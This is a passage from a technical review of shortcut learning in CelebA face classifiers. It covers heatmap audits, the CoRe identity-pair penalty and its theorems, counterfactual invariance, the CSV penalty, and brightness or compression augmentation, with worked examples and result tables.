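| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |

(For blond hair with pale skin, the running text gives the opposite direction, but the positive bias fits the table.)

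Brightening changed more answers than any other edit but had almost no bias, because the changes in the two directions cancelled out. Dash and colleagues rightly conclude that plain brightening can't reveal the skin-colour bias, but the classifier does respond to brightness. The left-right flip, a harmless edit that should be irrelevant to attractiveness, changed about 7% of answers, and brightening changed well over twice as many. The invented eyeglasses detector changes its answer on 22% of pictures, only slightly more often than this classifier did after brightening, but its bias is 0.22 because every change is towards "glasses". A report on a nuisance factor should therefore give both the number of changes and their direction.

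People judged the generated edits about as realistic as the unedited reconstructions, but a realistic face can still differ in more than hair and skin. The method also relies on a causal model that the researchers assumed, and they describe it as an early prototype unsuitable for deployment. For testing brightness itself, a plain brightness edit is probably better. It can wash out highlights or make dark images too dark to make out, but it doesn't change features such as hairstyle.

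### Maps of where a classifier looks

All of these tests require someone to name the nuisance factor first. Heatmaps are meant to reveal it by marking the parts of a picture that most affect the classifier's answer. Grad-CAM, the usual method, uses the last layers of a convolutional network, where each filter produces a map of where its pattern appears in the picture. It weights each map by how strongly the answer would change with that filter's output, then adds the maps into one coarse heatmap.

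Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, turn such maps into a number. They scale two maps $M_1$ and $M_2$ so that each adds up to 1, and compute

$$\text{Attention-IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i} M_{1,i}\, M_{2,i}}{\sum_{i} \left(\frac{M_{1,i} + M_{2,i}}{2}\right)^2}$$

over all positions $i$ in the picture. Identical maps score 1, and maps with no overlap score 0. If one map puts all its weight on the eyes and the other puts half on the eyes and half on an equally large area around the mouth, the score is 0.5 divided by 0.625, or 0.8. The mask score compares a classifier's map with an outline of the right feature, such as the hair. The heatmap score compares the maps for two attributes, such as blond hair and gender.

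The mask score was first tried on Waterbirds, where the strength of the correlation between bird and background could be set. As the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50% to 100%, worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%, and the overlap between the map and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42.

The results were less clear on CelebA. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on a subset of the photographs with outlines of facial features and found no strong relation between mask score and worst-group accuracy across 17 attributes. The map for lipstick extended well beyond the mouth and had a heatmap score of 0.94 with the map for gender, the highest of all attributes. Lipstick and gender are also the most strongly correlated pair, so a lipstick classifier could plausibly use the rest of the face.

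Eyeglasses scored 0.86 with gender, although the predictions for the two attributes were only weakly correlated. Serianni and colleagues suspected that both classifiers relied on the eye region for different reasons. They trained new gender classifiers, some only on people with glasses and some only on people without. Those trained on people with glasses, which cover the eyes, relied mainly on the mouth. The high score therefore came from the eyeglasses and gender classifiers using the same part of the face, not from a gender shortcut.

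Blond hair scored 0.72 with gender and wavy hair 0.65. When the researchers varied how strongly each was correlated with gender in the training data, the score for wavy hair rose and fell with the correlation, but the score for blond hair didn't change. They suggest that an unlabelled property connects blond hair with gender. The classifier's use of gender may also have changed without affecting the score, since two classifiers can use the same part of a face but take different information from it.

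OSCAR, a method from Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, deals with part of this problem by adding a reference model. For blond hair it compares three networks:

- the test model, trained on 4,975 blond women and 4,975 non-blond men but only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women
- the baseline, trained on 2,500 pictures from each group except blond men, for whom only 1,374 were available
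- a gender model, trained on the same pictures as the baseline

The researchers divide each picture into blocks and rank the blocks by their importance in each model's heatmap. A model's profile consists of each block's median rank over the test pictures. The researchers then remove what the baseline's profile predicts from the profiles of the test model and the gender model, and correlate what remains. A high partial correlation means that the test model differs from the baseline in much the same way as the gender model does.

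On CelebA this correlation was 0.96 to 0.97 for ResNet-50 and 0.85 to 0.86 for Inception V3, depending on how the researchers divided the pictures. It fell as they added blond men and non-blond women to the training data, and eventually became negative. The blocks responsible for it moved from the lower face towards the hair. These changes seem to conflict with the constant score for blond hair in Attention-IoU, but OSCAR started from a far stronger correlation in the training data and subtracts what a balanced classifier would use anyway.

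Achara and colleagues also tested whether a simple classifier could read gender from the test model's internal features. It ranked a random man above a random woman 98.2% of the time with the most skewed training data and 97.2% of the time with balanced data. The features encoded gender in both cases, though worst-group accuracy was very different. Here the maps were better than the features at showing whether the model used gender or only encoded it.

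To check the maps, they weakened the regions associated with gender at test time and strengthened those associated with the baseline. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8% for ResNet-50, while shuffled maps left it at 21.1% on average. For Inception V3 it rose from 17.2% to 38.0%, but shuffled maps gave 27.1%, with large variation between shuffles. The ResNet-50 result is good evidence that the marked regions affected the answers, but it doesn't establish which property of those regions the network used.

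That limitation is most serious for a property spread over the whole picture, such as brightness. A detector could judge exposure from the skin around the eyes, and its map would look the same as that of a detector that recognises eyeglass frames. If it judged exposure from the whole image, the map might be nearly flat, and OSCAR's ranking of blocks would then be mostly noise. OSCAR would also need a model trained to predict brightness, and that model's map would show where brightness is easiest to read. Neither method has a published test on brightness in CelebA.

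The nearest evidence concerns blur. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs to rely on a visible tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Heatmaps could pick out the tag when the investigator already suspected it and supplied pictures containing it. All the heatmap methods struggled to show reliance on blur, and they tended to highlight the tag even in networks that didn't use it. In a study with 200 participants, no explanation reliably led people to reject a faulty model when they hadn't been told what to look for.

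*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favorable conclusion about some explanation methods, which it tests by comparing explanations from models with and without a shortcut. Someone auditing a single finished detector usually has no shortcut-free version to compare it with, but they can brighten a few thousand photographs and count how many of the detector's answers change.

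## Penalising different answers for photographs of the same person

CelebA has about twenty photographs of each person on average. If someone wears glasses in two of them, the brightness, background and compression may differ, but the correct answer is the same. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's training penalty, CoRe (conditional variance regularisation), therefore discourages a detector from giving the two pictures different scores. Researchers don't have to specify in advance which nuisance factor might cause the difference.

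### The penalty for one pair

The method sorts the training photographs into $m$ identity sets $I_1, \dots, I_m$. Each set contains the photographs that show the same person and have the same label. Someone who appears both with and without glasses has two sets, so the penalty doesn't discourage the detector from responding to the glasses themselves. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{i\in I_j}\big(f_\theta(x_i)-\bar f_j\big)^2$$

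where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the logit for photograph $i$ and $\bar f_j$ is the average logit in set $j$. The first term, $L(\theta)$, is the average loss of standard training. The second is the average variance of the logits within the sets, multiplied by a chosen weight $\lambda$. A set with only one photograph has no variance and adds nothing to the penalty.

Suppose two photographs of the same glasses wearer have logits of 3 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 95% and 73%. Each logit is 1 away from their average of 2, so the variance is 1. The losses are 0.049 and 0.313, which average 0.181. If these were the only photographs and $\lambda$ were 1, the objective would be 1.181. Giving both photographs a logit of 2 would reduce it to 0.127.

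Both answers were already correct, and standard training would raise both logits further. With the penalty, training lowers the logit of 3 and raises the logit of 1. If the first photograph had the higher logit because it was brighter, the easiest way to bring the logits together may be to reduce the network's response to brightness.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen define four versions of the penalty, which use the variance or standard deviation of either the logits or the losses. The penalty for confident answers depends on the version. If two photographs of the same person have logits of 8 and 6, the variance of the logits is 1, but the standard deviation of the losses is only about 0.001. A test on a small set of CelebA photographs found no statistically significant difference between the four versions. Most of the experiments use the variance of the logits.

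An ordinary penalty on large weights also makes the logits vary less, but it shrinks the differences between people with and without glasses too. In the same small test, a stronger CoRe penalty lowered the ratio of the variance within identity sets to the variance between them, but a stronger weight penalty didn't.

### Why enough pairs remove a nuisance factor in a linear model

The first of two theorems about the penalty concerns a simple classifier, logistic regression applied directly to the pixels. It treats an image as

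$$x = x_{\text{core}} + W s$$

where $s$ lists the values of $q$ nuisance factors and the matrix $W$ describes how each of them changes the pixels. The person's identity and the label together determine the core part. The theorem also assumes that:

- among training photographs with the same person and label, the nuisance factors vary continuously in every direction around zero
- $W$ has full rank, so no nuisance factor's effect on the pixels is a combination of the others' effects
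- as the training set grows, the probability that it contains at least $q$ repeat photographs (those beyond the first in each identity set) approaches 1

Under these assumptions, a classifier trained in the standard way has an infinite worst-case loss with probability 1 if the nuisance factors can shift by any amount at test time. With an infinitely large $\lambda$, the worst-case loss of the CoRe classifier approaches the lowest that any classifier of this kind can achieve.

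The logit is $x^\top\theta$, so a shift of $\Delta$ in the nuisance factors changes it by $\Delta^\top W^\top\theta$. If $W^\top\theta$ isn't zero, some shifts make the logit arbitrarily wrong, and the loss grows without limit. Standard training would make $W^\top\theta$ exactly zero only if the nuisance factors' effects on the training loss cancelled exactly, which has probability zero when the factors vary continuously.

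An infinite $\lambda$ forces the two logits in every pair to be equal. The photographs in a pair have the same core part, so it drops out of their difference, leaving

$$(s_1 - s_2)^\top W^\top\theta = 0$$

Each pair gives one equation in the $q$ unknown entries of $W^\top\theta$. Suppose the nuisance factors are brightness and compression, and the classifier's responses to them are $u$ and $v$. If the first pair differs by 2 units of brightness and 1 of compression, then $2u + v = 0$. The classifier can still use brightness if its response to compression cancels the effect within this pair. If the second pair differs by 1 unit of brightness and −1 of compression, then $u - v = 0$. The two equations together give $u = v = 0$, so training then chooses the best weights among those that ignore both factors.

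This argument doesn't carry over easily to the brightness experiment. Brightening a photograph roughly multiplies its pixel values, so the difference between a photograph and its brighter copy is a dimmer copy of it. Each face therefore has its own nuisance direction. With enough such pairs, a linear classifier trained with an infinite $\lambda$ would have to give every photograph the same score. A neural network can avoid this because it can respond to relative contrast, but the theorem doesn't cover neural networks.

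A network could also rely entirely on the nuisance factor and still have a penalty of zero. In the compression experiment, the training pictures with glasses were all re-saved at low quality and the others were left unchanged. A network that gave every re-saved picture a logit of 5 and every other picture −5 would have a tiny loss and no variance within any identity set. A linear score can't do this, because if it changes with quality at all, it also changes between qualities of 25 and 35. The theorem's first assumption excludes such data, because it implies that pictures with different labels share some values of the nuisance factor. Presumably the small network in the experiment couldn't separate the two kinds of picture so sharply, since the penalty reduced its errors.

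### Moderate shifts and the choice of λ

The second theorem applies to more general classifiers but to smaller shifts. It measures the size of a shift, $\xi$, against how much the nuisance factors already vary among photographs with the same person and label. For a single factor with standard deviation $\sigma$, moving every picture by $\delta$ gives $\xi = \delta^2/\sigma^2$, so $\sqrt{\xi}$ is the number of standard deviations. The theorem states that the worst expected loss over all shifts up to size $\xi$ is

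$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] \;+\; \sqrt{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{standard deviation of the loss within identity sets}\big] \;+\; O(\max\{\xi,\zeta\})$$

where $\zeta$ is an upper limit on the variance of the nuisance factors within a set. It assumes that the expected loss changes smoothly with the shift, meaning that it is twice continuously differentiable with a bounded second derivative. The first two terms are exactly the objective for one version of the penalty, with $\lambda = \sqrt{\xi}$. Protection against a shift of two standard deviations therefore calls for a $\lambda$ of about 2.

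The proof replaces the loss with a straight line. If the loss has slope $h'$ at the current value of a nuisance factor, a shift of $\sqrt{\xi}$ standard deviations raises it by about $\sqrt{\xi}\,\sigma|h'|$, and $\sigma|h'|$ is approximately the standard deviation of the loss within the set. The curvature of the loss goes into the last term, which the penalty leaves out. In an invented example, a photograph with glasses has a logit of 2, and each standard deviation of darkening lowers it by 0.5:

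| Shift in standard deviations | Actual loss | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 2.13 | 0.60 |

The estimate is good for a shift of one standard deviation and far too low for a shift of eight. In the brightness experiment, the average brightness of pictures with glasses falls from about 120% of the original in training to about 80% in the flipped set. The edits have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so this is a shift of about two standard deviations. It is larger if one also counts the change in the shape of the distribution, and smaller if one counts natural differences between a person's photographs. The theorem's approximation is already rough for a shift of two standard deviations.

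It also describes expected losses in an unlimited population, but training estimates them from a limited number of photographs. It covers the version that uses the standard deviation of the loss, whereas most of the experiments use the variance of the logits.

Nobody knows the size of future shifts. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest using the largest $\lambda$ that doesn't considerably increase the loss on validation pictures. They found improvements over a wide range of values, so the choice needn't be exact. But ordinary validation pictures have the same correlation as the training pictures, so dropping a shortcut makes a detector worse on them. In one of the compression experiments, the error on matching pictures rose from 2% to 13%. A cautious developer would probably have stopped at a smaller $\lambda$ and kept more of the shortcut.

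### Results on altered and selected photographs

The CoRe networks have the same architecture as the standard ones. The table gives the number of repeat photographs used for the penalty and the error rates with standard training and with CoRe:

| Task and pairing | Repeat photographs | Matching set, standard → CoRe | Flipped set, standard → CoRe | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, brightness; different photographs | 2,000 | 4% → 6% | 37% → 25% | 14% |
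| Glasses, compression; different photographs | 5,000 | 2% → 13% | 65% → 28% | 23% |
| Glasses, compression; copies of the same photograph | 5,000 | 2% → 7% | 65% → 13% | 9% |
| Gender, with glasses as the nuisance factor; different photographs | 500 | 2.0% → 5.9% | 38.5% → 24.1% | 21% |

The last column gives the share of flipped pictures above which the CoRe network makes fewer mistakes overall. It is calculated from the other rates, assuming that future pictures are a mixture of the matching and flipped kinds. Standard training is better in all four cases if only one picture in twenty goes against the training correlation, and CoRe is better in all four if half do.

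The penalty also raises the training error from 0% to 6% for brightness, and to 10% for compression with different photographs. Some training pictures apparently have glasses too faint for the networks to detect without using the nuisance factor.

On the flipped sets, the penalty lowers the error by about a third for brightness and gender, and by more than half for compression, but the error is still well above the error on the matching sets. Some flipped pictures may be harder to classify, but the networks probably still use the nuisance factor to some extent.

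In the gender task, the results also depend on the share of men in the repeat photographs. As it rose from 50% to 100%, CoRe's error on the flipped set rose from 24.1% to 35.7%. Standard training also got worse, so CoRe kept a relative advantage of 28% to 39%. CoRe helped even when all the repeat photographs showed men, perhaps because learning that a man's score shouldn't depend on his glasses made the network less responsive to glasses on women too.

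The penalty still helped when the classifier had better features. With features from Inception V3, the large pretrained network, CoRe lowered the gender classifier's flipped error by a further 28%, from 30.3% to about 22%.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen propose the variance within identity sets as a rough warning sign of bias. If the variance on new pictures is much larger for a standard network than for a CoRe network, the standard network probably relies on nuisance factors. In the gender task, the variance was 74 for women and 31 for men after standard training, and 1.6 and 0.9 with CoRe. But the raw number is hard to interpret, because doubling every logit quadruples the variance without changing any answer. When the share of men among the repeat photographs went from 99% to 100%, the standard network's variance for women rose from 71 to 2,525, although its error on the flipped set stayed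 at about 50%. Dividing the variance within sets by the variance between them avoids this problem.

### Small sets of unaltered photographs

The penalty also reduced errors when no correlation had been induced. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen took the 50 people with the most CelebA photographs and divided them into five training sets, each with ten people and 287 to 296 pictures. The test pictures were balanced and showed other people. Across the five sets, classifiers trained the standard way misclassified 18.1% to 26.0% of the test pictures, and those trained with CoRe misclassified 14.8% to 21.5%. The relative reduction in error ranged from 9% to 28.6%.

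Each person has about thirty photographs, so a classifier that relies on a chance correlation with, say, the background incurs a larger penalty whenever the background varies among them. Training on more people also weakens chance correlations. In an earlier version of the experiment, CoRe lowered the error from 24.8% to 16.9% with ten people, but with 160 people and 4,386 photographs the error was comparable with and without the penalty. For unaltered photographs, the penalty is therefore most useful when a developer has many pictures of few people. The altered and selected sets provide the relevant evidence for correlations that remain however much data one collects.

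### Three ways of pairing

In the brightness and compression experiments, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compared three kinds of pair:

- two copies of the same photograph, with separately drawn brightness or compression
- two different photographs of the same person with the same label
- photographs of two different people with the same label

Copies of the same photograph worked best. With compression, using copies instead of different photographs lowered the flipped error from 28% to 13% and the error on the matching set from 13% to 7%.

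A likely reason is that the glasses look different in two photographs of the same person. One may show thin wire frames from the side and the other sunglasses from the front. The second should get a higher logit because the evidence is clearer, but the penalty discourages this difference. Training can then lower the penalty by making the classifier respond less to frames as well as to compression. In two copies of one photograph, by contrast, the frames differ only in how much the edit has degraded them.

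An artificial test with stick figures supports this explanation. The task was to tell children from adults, and the children moved more in the training pictures. Each pair showed the same figure at the same height, with slightly different movements. Using just 50 such pairs lowered the flipped error from 41% to 9%, while the matching error rose only from 3% to 4%.

Using copies requires knowing which nuisance factor to vary. The main advantage of using different photographs of one person is that they can reduce reliance on factors nobody has thought of. The brightness and compression tests only partly show this, because the experimenters gave each photograph its own random edit, so the pairs always differed in the factor that later changed.

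Pairs of photographs of different people test whether identity matters. For brightness, they improved on standard training much less than the other two kinds of pair did. For compression, the 2017 version of the paper reports only small differences between pairing two photographs of one person and pairing photographs of two people. The benefit for compression may have come mostly from comparing pictures with different compression, regardless of who was in them.

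In the gender task, identity did seem to matter. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen replaced the identity sets with two sets, all the men and all the women, and found no improvement on the flipped pictures. Penalising the variance of all the logits didn't help either. This makes sense, because a shortcut that nearly always agrees with the label gives similar scores to everyone with that label. Most of the men in the training pictures wore glasses and most of the women didn't, so relying on glasses kept the variance within each sex low. Pictures of the same man with and without glasses expose the shortcut, but they need to be compared with each other to have much effect.

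In the main text of the 2019 version, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen write that CoRe is "hardly affected" by the changing brightness, but its error rate in that experiment rises about fourfold, from 6% to 25%. The rise is larger with standard training, from 4% to 37%.

The remark seems to have been written about a different pairing. In the 2017 version, the same sentence describes an experiment with copies of the same photograph. The 2019 version repeats it in an appendix about that pairing, but also uses it in the main text, where the pairs are different photographs of one person. The error rates for the copies appear only in a bar chart without printed values, so the remark can't be checked precisely. For compression, where numbers are available, the error with copies still rose from 7% to 13%, so "hardly affected" would understate the change even there.

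### Factors that stay the same in all of a person's photographs

A pair of photographs can reveal a shortcut only if the nuisance factor differs between them. Suppose an eyeglasses detector gives men a higher score because most glasses wearers in CelebA are men. It will add the same amount to the score of every photograph of a particular man, so that amount does not affect the variance of his scores. The same problem arises with skin colour and face shape. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen exclude such cases from their first theorem by assuming variation in every nuisance direction, and they state that their guarantee does not hold without this assumption.

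The penalty therefore can't do much about the most studied shortcut in CelebA, using gender to predict blond hair. It might make the network rely less on shirt collars or neckties, since a man wears them in some photographs and not in others. But the network could then rely more on the shape of his face, which is the same in all of them.

A factor that could vary between photographs of the same person may not vary in the available pictures. Celebrities often appear in several photographs from the same event, with the same lighting and background. A developer who wants to reduce a classifier's reliance on brightness would need pictures from different occasions, or copies edited to change the brightness.

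The method also requires identifying photographs of the same person, but not throughout the collection. The gender experiment used only 500 repeat photographs among 16,982. Occasional identity errors shouldn't do much damage, because they only produce pairs of different people, which are less effective. A wrong eyeglasses label is potentially worse. If a person's bare face is labelled as having glasses, the penalty pushes its score towards that of a picture with glasses, which makes the network less likely to use the frames. Only about 3% of CelebA's positive eyeglasses labels are wrong.

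### When the right condition depends on what causes the label

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the property that such pairs are meant to produce. Let $X(z)$ be the image that would have resulted if the nuisance factor had the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

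Two copies of a photograph at different brightness levels are direct examples of $X(z)$ and $X(z')$. Two different photographs of the same person only approximate such a pair, because they differ in more than the nuisance factor.

Usually, nobody has such pairs for a nuisance factor that is hard to edit. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for a consequence of invariance that researchers can check in ordinary data, provided each example has a label for the nuisance factor $Z$. They find that the consequence depends on how the data arose:

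- If the label causes the image, the classifier's output must be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label.
- If the image causes the label, and a common cause connects the label with $Z$, the output must be independent of $Z$ over all examples together.
- If the image causes the label, but the connection with $Z$ arises only from how someone selected the data, the condition is again independence among examples with the same label. This case also requires that the parts of the image affected by $Z$ give no further information about the label once $Z$ and the unaffected parts are known.

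In the causal model for eyeglasses the label causes the image, so the first case applies. Its condition is the one that Yi and colleagues use for blond hair and gender: the detector should give bright and dark pictures of glasses wearers the same distribution of scores, and likewise for pictures without glasses. The corresponding penalty adds up the differences between these distributions:

$$\sum_{y}\text{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z=0,\,Y=y),\;P(f(X)\mid Z=1,\,Y=y)\big)$$

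Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. The penalty for the second case compares all the bright pictures with all the dark ones, regardless of label.

Using the wrong penalty can reduce accuracy. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of bright and dark pictures, and glasses appear in 80% of the bright ones and 20% of the dark ones. A perfect detector labels four times as many bright pictures as dark ones "glasses", so it violates the condition for the second case. Any detector that applies the label equally often to both groups must mislabel at least 30% of the pictures.

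The image arguably caused the "Attractive" label, since the label records a labeller's judgment of the picture. If attractive people also tend to appear in brighter photographs for some outside reason, the condition for the second case could be the right one. The same set of faces may therefore need different penalties for different attributes.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee invariance, because the condition concerns the distribution of scores, which can stay the same while individual answers change. With the "Attractive" classifier that Dash and colleagues tested, for example, the changes caused by brightening almost cancelled out. Comparing each picture with its own brightened copy, as the CoRe penalty does, would reveal those changes.

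The condition can also fail for an invariant detector if the causal model leaves something out. Being outdoors makes pictures brighter and also makes people more likely to wear sunglasses instead of clear lenses. A detector that uses only the eyewear might give higher scores in bright pictures because dark lenses are easier to see. The penalty for the first case would penalise this as dependence on brightness. Comparing pairs of copies avoids this error because both copies show the same lenses.

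Veitch and colleagues prove a guarantee for cases where the label causes the image, as their model assumes. The invariant classifier with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution remains the best invariant classifier after the link between label and nuisance factor changes, as long as the share of each label stays the same. However, a classifier that isn't invariant can be better in every setting. For example, reflections on lenses are good evidence of glasses, but an invariant detector can't use them because they also depend on the lighting.

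### Conditional penalties tested on blond hair

Veitch and colleagues tested their penalties on text. For CelebA, the closest evidence comes from Yi and colleagues, whose task was to recognise blond hair with gender as the nuisance factor. Their penalty, conditional spurious variation, compares the average losses $L_{y,z}$ of groups with the same label:

$$\text{CSV} = \sum_y P(y)\Big[\max_z L_{y,z} - \min_z L_{y,z}\Big]$$

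Suppose the average loss is 1.2 for blond men, 0.2 for blond women, 0.05 for non-blond men and 0.10 for non-blond women. Blond people make up 15% of the training pictures, so the CSV is $0.15 \times 1.0 + 0.85 \times 0.05$, or about 0.19. Yi and colleagues prove that if only the mix of men and women within each hair colour changes, the expected loss can differ from the training loss by at most the CSV plus the usual gap between training and new data. The CSV penalty addresses gender directly because it compares men with women, whereas the CoRe penalty compares photographs of one person.

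They trained a ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, in several ways. Blond men were the worst group in each case shown here:

| Method | Gender labels in training | Accuracy, blond men | Accuracy, all test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV penalty | yes | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO, which minimises the highest group loss | yes | 88.3% | 93.7% |
| Sampling balanced by hair colour and gender | yes | 85.6% | 91.9% |
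| CSV penalty, version without gender labels | no | 76.9% | 93.3% |
| Sampling balanced by hair colour | no | 62.2% | 93.3% |

The CSV method also samples the groups equally when it estimates the penalty, so balanced sampling is the fairest comparison. CSV's accuracy on blond men is 6.2 percentage points higher than balanced sampling's, a difference of about 11 of the 180 blond men in the test split. CSV's lead over group DRO is about 6 men, which could easily be chance. The gain of 14.7 points, or about 26 men, without gender labels is more convincing.

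That last version replaces the groups' average losses with the highest and lowest losses among pictures of the same hair colour. It resembles the penalty that used only the class label and failed in the gender experiment by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen. One difference may be that this version emphasises the most badly misclassified pictures, which in this task probably include many blond men, whereas a variance over all the logits mostly reflects the much more numerous ordinary pictures.

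Yi and colleagues list CoRe among earlier invariance penalties and object that these penalties need labels for the setting in which each picture was taken. This is wrong for CoRe, which needs identity labels and treats the setting as unknown. They didn't include CoRe in their comparison.

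## Training on altered and generated images

A developer who suspects a brightness shortcut can also brighten and darken the training pictures and then train in the standard way, without a penalty or identity labels. This is a form of data augmentation, which means altering training pictures or adding altered copies of them. The brightness changes help only if they weaken the relation between brightness and the label.

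### Independent changes and copies that keep the relation

Suppose a training set has 500 pictures with glasses, 400 of them bright, and 500 without glasses, 400 of them dark. The table shows what three kinds of augmentation do to the counts:

| Training set | Bright, glasses | Dark, glasses | Bright, no glasses | Dark, no glasses | Accuracy of brightness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 80% |
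| Plus one copy of each picture, brightness following the same rule | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 80% |
| Plus one copy of each picture, brightness chosen by coin toss | 650 | 350 | 350 | 650 | 65% |
| Every picture replaced by a coin-toss version | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |

Adding copies whose brightness follows the original rule doubles the count of every combination of brightness and attribute, so brightness stays as useful to the classifier as before. Adding copies with random brightness weakens the relation between brightness and the attribute, but the relation remains in the originals. It disappears only if every picture is replaced with a copy whose brightness is random. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) likewise proves that a simple linear classifier trained on unlimited data puts no weight on a shortcut if every training example gets an independent random value of the nuisance factor.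 In simulations where only half of the examples got one, the classifier kept some weight on the shortcut.

The compression experiment is an example of the second row. When Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen added re-saved copies of 5,000 pictures with glasses, a classifier trained the standard way still got about 65% of the flipped set wrong. All the copies had both glasses and low quality, so the two remained as strongly related as before. The CoRe penalty could use the copies because it compares the two versions of each picture, while standard training does not use the pairing.

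Colour gave a similar result in a task that involved telling elephants from horses. The experimenters added grey versions of 250 elephant pictures, for a training set of 1,850. Elephants are already nearly grey, so the additions did not break the link between colour and animal. The standard network misclassified 24% of ordinary test pictures, and 52% when the horses were grey and the elephants reddish brown. Augmentation was more useful in their experiment with handwritten digits, where they rotated copies by random angles unrelated to the digit. There the penalty needed far fewer copies to reach the same error.

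### A random change is not a random brightness

Most augmentation software multiplies a picture's brightness by a random factor. A bright picture therefore tends to stay brighter than a dark one, and some of the relation between brightness and the face attribute remains even if the software alters every picture.

The invented eyeglasses detector from the discussion of test sets shows how much. Its brightness score averaged +1 for pictures with glasses and −1 for pictures without, with a standard deviation of 1. Adding an independent random change with standard deviation $\tau$ to every training picture leaves the averages alone but raises the variance to $1+\tau^2$. The best weight on brightness then falls from 1 to

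$$w = \frac{1}{1+\tau^2}$$

while the weight on the glasses stays at 1.5. On a flipped set of unaltered pictures, the errors are:

| Spread of the random change, $\tau$ | Weight on brightness | Error on the flipped set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 7.2% |

A detector that ignored brightness would have an error of 6.7%. The shortcut nearly disappears only when the random changes in brightness are about twice as large as the natural differences in brightness between pictures. Changes that large can also wash out or blacken real photographs.

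A developer could instead measure each picture's brightness and rescale it to a randomly chosen target. Average brightness would then carry no information about the label, but traces of the original exposure might still do so. For example, darkening a picture doesn't restore the detail lost in an overexposed forehead.

Compression is harder to randomise because nobody can undo it. If the pictures with glasses come from a heavily compressed source, the developer has to degrade the pictures without glasses to match, and so trains the detector on worse pictures. Re-saving everything at random high qualities wouldn't be enough, because traces of the earlier coarse rounding remain after a gentler save.

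Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, state the general condition. Let $h_d$ be the features that depend on the setting, such as the light, and $h_y$ those that depend on the label, such as the frames. The process $f$ turns both into an image. Augmentation can stand in for a real change of setting if

$$\text{aug}\big(f(h_d, h_y)\big) = f\big(\text{do}(h_d),\, h_y\big)$$

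where $\text{do}(h_d)$ means setting those features from outside. In other words, editing the finished photograph must give the picture that the camera would have taken in different light. JPEG compression meets the condition almost perfectly, because a website's compression is itself an edit to a finished photograph. A brightness edit imitates a longer or shorter exposure fairly well. It is a poor imitation of going outdoors, which also moves the shadows, changes the colour of the light and puts reflections on the lenses.

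Ilse and colleagues also propose a way to choose among edits such as changes to brightness, hue or rotation. For each edit, they train a classifier to recognise the setting from the altered pictures, then keep the edit that makes the setting hardest to recognise. The method needs labels for the setting, which CelebA lacks. They acknowledge that an edit may miss some features that depend on the setting or damage some that depend on the label. It can still help if it removes more misleading information than useful information.

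### Paul and Burlina's ten factors

All of this assumes that the developer already suspects brightness. In *Robustness and Adaptation to Hidden Factors of Variation*, Paul and Burlina (2022) used an image generator to find nuisance factors. They trained it on CelebA with ten extra input numbers, $C_1$ to $C_{10}$, which a second network had to recover from the finished picture, so each number had to control something visible. The generator also received the age label, which was meant to keep age separate from the ten factors. People then named the factors by looking at what changed in the pictures.

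Paul and Burlina tested a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, that predicted age from face images of 128 by 128 pixels. They generated faces with each factor spread evenly from −2 to 2, sorted them into ten bins, and computed the accuracy gap for each factor. A factor resembling lighting had the largest gap, 8.8 percentage points, followed by a factor resembling skin colour with 7.2. The third-largest gap was only 3.6 points.

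They tried three remedies, each aimed at one factor at a time:

- **Generated variants.** They added generated faces to the training set, with the factor drawn evenly from −2 to 2 whatever the age label, so factor and label were independent in the added pictures.
- **An adversary.** A second network tried to read the factor from the classifier's internal features, given the correct age label. The two networks trained in alternation, and the classifier learned features that made the adversary fail.
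- **A consistency term.** They generated the same face with two values of the factor and penalised the classifier for giving different probabilities.

The consistency term measures the difference between the two predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. If the classifier gives "young" a probability of 0.9 in one version of a face and 0.6 in the other, the divergence is $0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}$, or about 0.23. Like the CoRe penalty, the consistency term compares two versions of one face, but here a generator produces both.

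For lighting, Paul and Burlina report gaps on generated faces and also on real photographs, which they sorted into ten bins by measured brightness. The highest accuracies in this table are the lowest plus the gap:

| Remedy for the lighting factor | Overall accuracy | Generated faces, worst to best bin | Gap | Real photographs, worst to best bin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 69.8–78.6% | 8.8 | 78.2–84.3% | 6.1 |
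| Generated variants | 79.5% | 86.3–87.4% | 1.0 | 79.9–86.8% | 6.9 |
| Adversary | 74.1% | 84.4–85.7% | 1.4 | 68.0–78.4% | 10.4 |
| Consistency term | 80.4% | 67.9–75.8% | 7.9 | 78.1–82.7% | 4.6 |

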